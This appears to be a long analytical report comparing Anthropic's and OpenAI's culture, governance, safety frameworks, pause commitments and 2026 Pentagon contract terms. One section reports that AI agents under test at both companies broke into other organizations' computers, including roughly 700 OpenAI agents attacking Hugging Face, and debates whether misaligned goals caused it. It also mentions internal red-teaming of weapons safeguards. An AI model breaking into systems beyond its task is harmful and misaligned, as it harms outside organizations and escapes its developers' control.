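The causes that Hao, Hagey and Jin report are hard to classify, so the table lists each one with its most obvious label and a reason to doubt that label.

| Reported cause | Obvious label | Why the label may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How seriously to take catastrophic risk from AI | Culture | It may have been a difference between individuals, not between shared norms |
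| The idea of selling AGI to nuclear powers | Culture | OpenAI needed money, which is a matter of structure |
| Altman's conflicting promises about who was in charge | Structure | The harm was to Amodei's trust in Altman |
| Brockman's exclusion from the language project | Personal conflict | Whoever ran the project had influence over OpenAI's most important research |
| Credit and publicity | Personal conflict | Recognition also brings influence inside a company |
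| The demand to report to the board | Structure | It may have rested on distrust |
| The 75/25 memo | Structure | The proposed mix expressed a view of what a lab is for |

Amodei's demand to report to the board is the clearest example of how hard it is to determine his motives. The change would have meant he no longer took orders from Altman, the chief executive, and would have made him Altman's equal on research. He could have wanted this because he sought power, or because he thought Altman misled people and wanted to tell the directors himself what was going on.

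In 2019 Amodei had accepted a promotion, equal publicity and a direct line to Altman, but within months they were fighting again. If he had wanted only status, these concessions should have done more to satisfy him, although ambitious people sometimes want more after getting what they asked for. A new reporting line would probably not have been enough to keep him because he also refused to work with Brockman.

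Fear of AI and distrust of Altman may also have reinforced each other. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, and considered this behavior immoral and a possible danger to humanity. Someone who saw AI as an ordinary product might have found the same habits normal for a Silicon Valley executive. Amodei said in 2026 that disagreements about safety would not have made him leave a leader he trusted. If it took both fear and distrust to make him leave, the decision can't be divided into a share explained by each.

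### A "clean experiment"

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that running a "clean experiment" is more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. He meant a demonstration that other companies could copy. The split can't isolate the effect of culture, because the people who left chose to leave and may already have differed from those who stayed.

Suppose a lab has 100 employees who rate their concern about AI risk from 0 to 10. Ten rate it 9 and ninety rate it 5, so the average is 5.4. If the ten leave to start a new lab, the new lab averages 9 and the old one 5. The 4-point gap comes entirely from who left, since nobody changed their mind.

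Anthropic's founders chose whom to work with as well as choosing to leave OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei were siblings, and Daniela was married to Holden Karnofsky, who had been on OpenAI's board. Their circle at OpenAI was nicknamed "the pandas", and Dario had worn a panda outfit to Daniela's wedding. He advises anyone with a vision to take some people they trust and go off together. The departures were therefore not a dozen independent judgments of OpenAI. Some people may have left because of how the company behaved, and others because the colleagues they most wanted to work with were leaving.

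The founders also took rare skills with them. Few people had built a model like GPT-3, and investors were willing to give some of them billions of dollars to do it again. Anthropic's later choices therefore depend on what its founders could afford as well as what they believed. If equally worried people without those skills had resigned, they could not have started a frontier lab, and nobody would now cite their resignations as evidence about culture.

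Amodei's departure changed OpenAI too, which makes it an imperfect comparison for Anthropic. He and Sutskever had set its research direction together. When it announced his departure, OpenAI also put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, as part of changes meant to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Losing a research chief who wanted more safety work, and putting research and products under one executive, may have changed how OpenAI behaved.

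Comparing a new lab with the one its founders left can exaggerate the new lab's caution, because their departure may have made the old lab less cautious. Suppose an undivided lab would have tested its next model for 6 weeks. Its most cautious people leave, and afterward the old lab tests for 4 weeks and the new one for 8. Only 2 weeks of that 4-week gap come from the new lab testing for longer than the undivided lab would have, and the other 2 come from the old lab testing for less time.

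Other influences can shrink the gap between the two companies. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that the growing AI safety community supplied new staff to both, so OpenAI replaced some of the worried people it had lost. Amodei also hoped that rivals would copy Anthropic's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". If they did, the labs would become more alike, and someone comparing them might conclude that Anthropic's values had no effect even though they had affected the whole industry.

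### What the departure does show

The split is still good evidence that a lab's structure does not determine what its people think and do. Those who left and the leaders who stayed had worked for the same employer on the same models, probably for similar pay, and had all agreed to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their financial stake. Yet they disagreed so strongly that some gave up their positions. Sutskever is the closest comparison, since he led research alongside Amodei and stayed. But Sutskever was a co-founder, unlike Amodei, who had had to ask for equal publicity.

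The argument in the group house shows that Amodei had views on how to handle dangerous technology before OpenAI employed him, so OpenAI's structure can't have produced them. They more likely came from his earlier life and from a social circle that included Karnofsky. This is evidence about only one founder's convictions, though he is an important one.

But a lab's culture depends on more than its members' individual convictions. An engineer who thinks a new model needs more tests, like a nurse who sees a senior surgeon skip a step, may or may not speak up, depending partly on what her colleagues expect. The people who resigned in 2020 showed something about their own values, or at least about how little they trusted Altman. Their leaving did not show that OpenAI had a careless culture, because most of its staff stayed, and people stay in jobs for many reasons. It also could not show that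 Anthropic had a careful culture, because Anthropic did not yet have a workforce.

The pandas, a small group inside OpenAI, come closest to being a separate culture because they may have had their own norms. But friendship and shared beliefs could explain their departure just as well. Better evidence of a culture's influence would be people who joined Anthropic without strong views on AI risk and came to act differently because their new colleagues expected it.

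### What the leavers gave up

A resignation is stronger evidence of someone's values when they give up a lot to leave. Amodei gave up a vice presidency and access to enough computing power to train GPT-3, with no guarantee that he would have either again. The money he gave up is harder to estimate. Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023, according to court documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI cited in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. As a co-founder, Sutskever probably held more than Amodei would have, so this figure probably overstates what a senior researcher could have gained by staying three more years.

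Anthropic is now worth far more than that. Kahn put its value at $183 billion in December 2025, and a Bloomberg interview in June 2026 was titled *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). At the later figure, a stake of about 0.4 percent would match Sutskever's $4 billion. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's value has also risen since 2023, but a founder who kept even a small share of Anthropic did not end up making a financial sacrifice.

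The founders could not know this in 2020. Amodei told Kahn that they had no idea how or when they would make money. Suppose a founder expected to own 2 percent of a company that had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching $10 billion and would otherwise be worthless. That stake would be worth $10 million on average. If the founder expected $15 million from OpenAI shares by staying, leaving would cost $5 million. If the chance were one in five, the stake would be worth $40 million on average, and leaving would pay better. Whether resigning was a financial sacrifice therefore depended on odds that the founders could only guess.

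Founding a company also gave Amodei the control and credit he had fought for at OpenAI. He might have left whether he cared only about safety or only about being in charge, so his decision does not show which mattered more to him. The people who followed him without becoming founders may be slightly better evidence. Kahn counts seven founders, whereas Hagey and Jin count the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others among those who left, so several people probably gave up their jobs without getting a founder's power or fame. They could still hope for valuable shares in a start-up, but they had much less reason than Amodei to leave over a quarrel among executives about who reported to whom.

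## What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since the split

As Anthropic and OpenAI come to serve the same kinds of customers and need similarly huge sums of money, their conduct should remain different if Anthropic's culture has an effect of its own, or become more alike if structure dominates.

The best test of a lab's culture is conduct that costs it money, because a lab can do a lot of safety work for ordinary business reasons. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered three incentives for such work: it can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its models more useful, as training on human feedback did. They left out the companies' values, partly because it was unclear how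 values would affect the choice of research topics. Given these incentives, a long list of safety papers is weak evidence of a cautious culture. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic or OpenAI giving up money that the other, with the same incentives, chose to take.

### Money, customers and computing power

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and had about 40 staff a year later, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. Amazon committed up to $4 billion that September and another $4 billion in November 2024, and its cloud business became Anthropic's main partner for training models. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a record $81.3 billion offering, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record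 IPO* (2026) reports. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

OpenAI has moved into Anthropic's market. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that businesses, once only 30 percent of OpenAI's sales, now account for most of them. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said the company had struggled at first to sell AI agents that write code, where Anthropic's Claude Code was ahead. In November he also said he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

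Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing backer, has also invested in Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately at the time of the listing. Amazon and Google each already held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and some of its investors profit when AI labs buy more chips and server time.

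OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's right to benefit from AGI. According to leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI only once its technology could generate $100 billion in profits. The paper suggests that such a threshold may reward delay, or vagueness about what a model can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar models differently, contract terms like these could be the reason.

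### Who controls each company

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explained that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer for the company even if they thought he was the wrong owner, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The form still leaves a company wide leeway to decide what benefits the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's legal duty a "bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. But OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since its 2025 restructuring, so the form alone can't explain a difference in conduct.

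The companies differ more in who chooses the directors and who can sell shares.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of seven and nominates a fourth; other shareholders elect three | The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, appoints the board |
| Founders' power | Seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters | No equivalent voting share |
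| Major outside investors | Amazon and Google | Microsoft |
| Staff shares | Public market since November 2026 | No public market yet |

Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic run its Trust. The Tech Portal says they elected four of the seven directors, which would be a majority. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust's nominee for the seventh seat needs the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

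If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous and the founders wanted to release it, the three directors elected by the Trust might oppose the three elected by a shareholder vote that the founders dominate. The deciding vote would belong to someone the founders could have rejected. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's listing documents that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust therefore helps protect Anthropic from outside investors but can't reliably restrain its founders. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive depends on a board that he does not elect.

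Anthropic's structure complicates the comparison because it gives its seven founders unusual freedom to act on their convictions. If Anthropic turns down money that OpenAI accepts, the founders' power to ignore shareholders may have made that possible. Turning it down also wouldn't mean that the rest of the staff share a norm of caution.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders lose their majority. Control would then change while most of the staff stayed, which might show more about structure than anything so far, although the founders' departure could also change the culture.

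Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for a few months, especially as it could keep selling its existing ones. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. Share sales in November brought in more than $100 billion more. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, because its total commitments are almost four times all that cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported Amodei as saying that if Anthropic stays on the sidelines it will "lose and stop existing as a company". Anthropic's culture could affect whether it delays a release by three months, but it has much less influence over whether the company stops altogether.

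Staff at both companies own shares that gain value as the business grows. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, whereas its founders have to wait up to a year. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Guiso and colleagues found that employees rate integrity lower at publicly traded firms, and the companies' different listing dates could help test whether going public is the cause. If Anthropic's conduct deteriorates in 2027 while OpenAI is still private, the listing might be to blame. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI chose to wait, and because its staff already know that a listing is likely, which could change its conduct before any shares trade.

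### Scores for safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Several researchers checked the scores, but the scores still depend on judgment.

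| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34% | 33% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 49% | 35% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| A standing advisory committee on risk | 10% | 90% |
| A board committee on risk | 25% | 90% |
| A body that challenges management | 25% | 50% |

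Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall scores are nearly the same, and both are well above the median of 18 percent. If Anthropic's culture made it much more careful than OpenAI, you might expect a larger gap.

The companies put different safeguards in writing. Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation. However, OpenAI had a permanent group of safety advisers and a board committee that could review management's decisions, which the board could reverse. Anthropic had neither, though its Trust received reports on models before their release.

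Stelling and colleagues put the speak-up score under "risk culture", but a reporting channel is a formal arrangement, so this report counts it as structure. Like the Michigan nurses' permission to stop a procedure, it works only if people dare to use it. Anthropic also scored 50 percent for building staff awareness of risk, mainly because its policy required regular information security training. Both scores may reflect what Anthropic's leaders care about, but neither measures whether an engineer who delays a launch earns her colleagues' respect, so the evidence on culture itself is unclear.

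The grades also apply only to documents, and a company can do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its model Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework promised. They graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In that earlier version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

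Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks without explanation. Anthropic also now publishes reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

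This was real safety work, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded. It can also revise its other rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated risk thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Because the company can change these thresholds, they restrict it less than a promise to stop would.

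Anthropic's removal of the pledge is the clearest case of convergence. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a stricter promise and gave it up in the same month that investors valued the company at $380 billion. Shortly before, in the interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Amodei had called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "incredible".

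Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lab that stops alone lets less careful companies take the lead, so even a very cautious lab could drop the pledge. That may justify the decision, but defenders who make this reply concede much of the structural argument. If a cautious lab and a reckless one would both continue whenever a rival is close behind, caution doesn't affect whether they pause then, though it could still affect how they test or release their models.

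The law may also have contributed. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, which gives every lab a reason to promise less.

### Incidents, pauses and outside evaluators

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

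Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported a much broader pause at OpenAI, which covered the training of its latest models.

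The two companies acted similarly here, though OpenAI's pauses were broader. OpenAI also had the larger incident to deal with, so its broader pauses don't show that it is the more cautious company. According to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack. To compare the two cultures, you would need to know what Anthropic would have done after an incident of that size. Both companies also had customers and officials to reassure, which gave them a reason to pause whatever their staff believed. Anthropic's pause came six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a written promise was evidently not necessary for a short one.

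The companies' explanations might be better evidence of their cultures than the pauses. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained its break-ins better than misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from the letter. One would expect a company with a strong safety culture to consider the more worrying explanation early. But this is only one letter, and lawyers may have shaped it.

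On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab and check what it does. The news agency ANI reported that Altman soon promised OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have thus promised to meet a stricter standard, but how much the evaluators can see and whether they can publish their findings will matter more than the promise.

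As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents, the company would admit evaluators whether or not other labs did, but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model it considered unsafe but would otherwise keep up with its rivals. Both are only statements of intent for now. They would be tested if Anthropic had doubts about the safety of a finished model while OpenAI was selling a better one.

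### Choices that cost money

Calvin and Amodei have argued publicly about whether Anthropic still acts on its mission. Calvin listed the removal of the pause pledge, $500 billion in compute deals and a draft law that would override some state AI rules. Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delay of Mythos (a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations), the refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for a California safety law and a gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each choice. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

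Each man picked his own examples, so we can't settle the matter from their lists. Looking for choices that both companies faced is more useful.

Export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, are such a choice. They hold back Chinese competitors, so both companies stand to benefit. Amodei supports them, while OpenAI no longer does, according to Mowshowitz. Their shared commercial interest doesn't explain this difference, but their different political bets might. To Vima reported that Brockman gave $25 million to a political group that supports President Trump, whose administration Anthropic was suing for excluding it from Pentagon business. OpenAI may have decided that good relations with the government mattered more than the controls. Values could have influenced that decision too, though a difference in executives' politics doesn't show that the two workforces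 have different norms.

The companies also clearly differ on advertising. OpenAI began showing ads to people who use ChatGPT free or on its cheapest plan, and Anthropic mocked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial. OpenAI was still mainly a consumer company in late 2025, so it had more to gain from ads. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to criticize them. To Vima reported that Anthropic's own staff know its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. If a reputation for restraint attracts customers, a company may show restraint without believing in it. The structural explanation will be easier to judge if OpenAI keeps its ads after businesses have come to dominate its revenue, or if Anthropic starts selling ads once it has a large free audience.

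The timing of the listings seems to contradict the popular image of both companies, because Altman, taken at his word, gave up money for safety and Amodei did not. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Anthropic listed two months later.

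But in June OpenAI was already considering delaying its IPO, because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Safety may have been another reason by September, after the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence is unclear, which is a reason not to accept Anthropic's explanations of its own costly choices more readily than Altman's.

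### Whether Anthropic changed OpenAI

Amodei has an answer to people who think convergence counts against Anthropic's culture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes how one company can affect the others' choices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

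If Anthropic succeeds in influencing its rivals, labs can become alike because one raised the other's standards. But if every difference counts as proof of Anthropic's culture and every similarity as proof of its influence, no evidence could count against either claim. Evidence of influence has to be something that shared pressure would not also produce. If Anthropic's influence is the cause, Anthropic should adopt a practice first, and its rivals should then move toward its standard rather than the reverse. Labs that compete with Anthropic for staff should follow sooner than labs that don't, and the practice should spread even where no law requires it.

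Safety frameworks fit the first part of this prediction. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. The later spread of frameworks is harder to credit to Anthropic, because companies promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them, and European and Californian law now refers to them. Google DeepMind competes for many of the same researchers, yet its framework scored 20 percent, below those of Meta and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. If recruits' opinions had been the main pressure on companies, Google DeepMind's framework should have scored higher.

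The promise of embedded evaluators is a better case. Anthropic made it first, and Altman explicitly offered to match it. OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure the public after the summer's incidents and might have invited more outside scrutiny anyway, but it probably took the idea of embedding evaluators from Amodei's proposal.

The pause pledge is evidence against the influence argument, because Anthropic held a stricter standard than its rivals for more than two years and then moved toward theirs. A calculation may explain why the evaluators spread and the pledge did not. Suppose a practice costs OpenAI $20 million a year, and going without it costs $50 million in lost recruits and higher pay. OpenAI should copy the practice even if nobody there believes in it. If the practice is a pause that would cost $5 billion in sales, avoiding the same $50 million loss would not justify it. On this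 account, Anthropic's values can change what OpenAI does only by changing OpenAI's incentives, and only when copying a practice costs less than going without it.

Amodei's evidence for the mechanism is his own experience of recruiting. Mowshowitz questions this evidence because people who want a job at Anthropic have to seem like a good fit, so they may praise a practice they don't much care about. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. They might still adopt good practices as a result, but that would be weak evidence that Anthropic's values had spread.

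Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic sets its example while racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race too. He notes that Amodei concedes a lab can influence the rest of the industry from second place. Yet Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". In its listing documents, Anthropic also gives a commercial reason to stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Labs influence each other at least as visibly in products as in safety. Brockman said that OpenAI's coding agent got little attention while Claude Code was prominent, and that OpenAI responded by concentrating on improving its own product.

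## One request to several labs: the Pentagon's 2026 contract terms

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted AI labs to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply models for classified work, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

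Comparing how the labs responded to the Pentagon's request is a better test of what differs inside them than comparing their histories, because a demand that every lab received can't explain why only one refused it. The labs still differ in structure, staff and resources, so the comparison doesn't isolate culture. It also works only if the labs faced the same demand and the same penalty for refusing.

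### The demand and the replies

The labs started from similar positions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Reuters reported. But Anthropic had been working on the government's classified networks since June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), so it already had an arrangement to defend.

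The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit, recounts the dispute in detail. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

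Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

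Altman announced OpenAI's deal the same day, The Intercept (2026) reported. Google signed two months later, at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic was by then the only major lab without a deal. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

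### Two rulings on the designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism of the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the broader law also required malicious intent.

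The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the law the appeals court considered. Michael said on 20 November that the military was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

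The courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic, and the reason affects how good a test the episode is. The appeals court held that the government punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If so, any other lab that refused could have expected the same punishment. But if the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, as Lin found, a lab that refused quietly might have been punished less.

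The emails give some support to Lin's finding. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." That would be a strange thing to write to a company he believed might sabotage the Pentagon's weapons. The email also suggests that the two sides were not far apart on the wording. The labs' positions may have differed much less than the outcomes did, even though one lab was banned and another got a contract.

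### How similar the terms were

The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic said its bans on these two uses had never affected a government mission. So they were arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He took this as a demand to approve military operations, while Amodei said no private company should have such a role.

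A promise to use AI only lawfully could also permit mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the government can lawfully buy people's data from commercial brokers and have AI analyze it. An AI model could combine records of someone's movements, purchases and contacts into a detailed picture of their life, and an agency could do this for millions of Americans without breaking its promise.

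OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of its contract and says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. Google also says it opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but press reports describe much looser terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
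|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance | A ban on deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | A ban on directing them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
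| Safety filters | No power to block the Pentagon's use of Claude | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

On 2 March, after signing the contract, OpenAI added the ban on surveillance with purchased data. The contract's limit on weapons still requires human control of a weapon only if the law or Pentagon policy does. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit just by changing its policy.

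OpenAI's contract could still protect its limits better in practice than Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved, and says it can verify that the Pentagon respects the limits. Anthropic had a stricter ban but could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. But The Intercept warned readers not to expect any proof of OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI has published only part of the contract.

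The experts who spoke to Nolan thought Google's deal was the weakest. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock noted that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, but Google's did not. Google also can't veto what the government does with its models, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

The labs therefore didn't all answer the same question. OpenAI said that Anthropic's objections concerned the drafts Anthropic had seen by then, so Anthropic may have turned down a worse offer than OpenAI accepted. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab and said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Amodei gave a harsher explanation in a memo to his staff that leaked in March, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and saying the government disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump.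 In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

The timing differed too. OpenAI signed as the Pentagon was dropping a supplier of classified AI, which may have given OpenAI more bargaining power. By the time Google signed, it had seen the government try to cut a rival off from every military contractor, and it knew that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed. Google may have accepted weaker terms because refusing had become riskier, not because it cared little about the limits.

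### Google's staff objected and its managers signed

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees published a letter on the day Google signed, urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of work. A Google DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the terms "shameful" and later resigned. Staff in London also sought to unionize over the company's military work.

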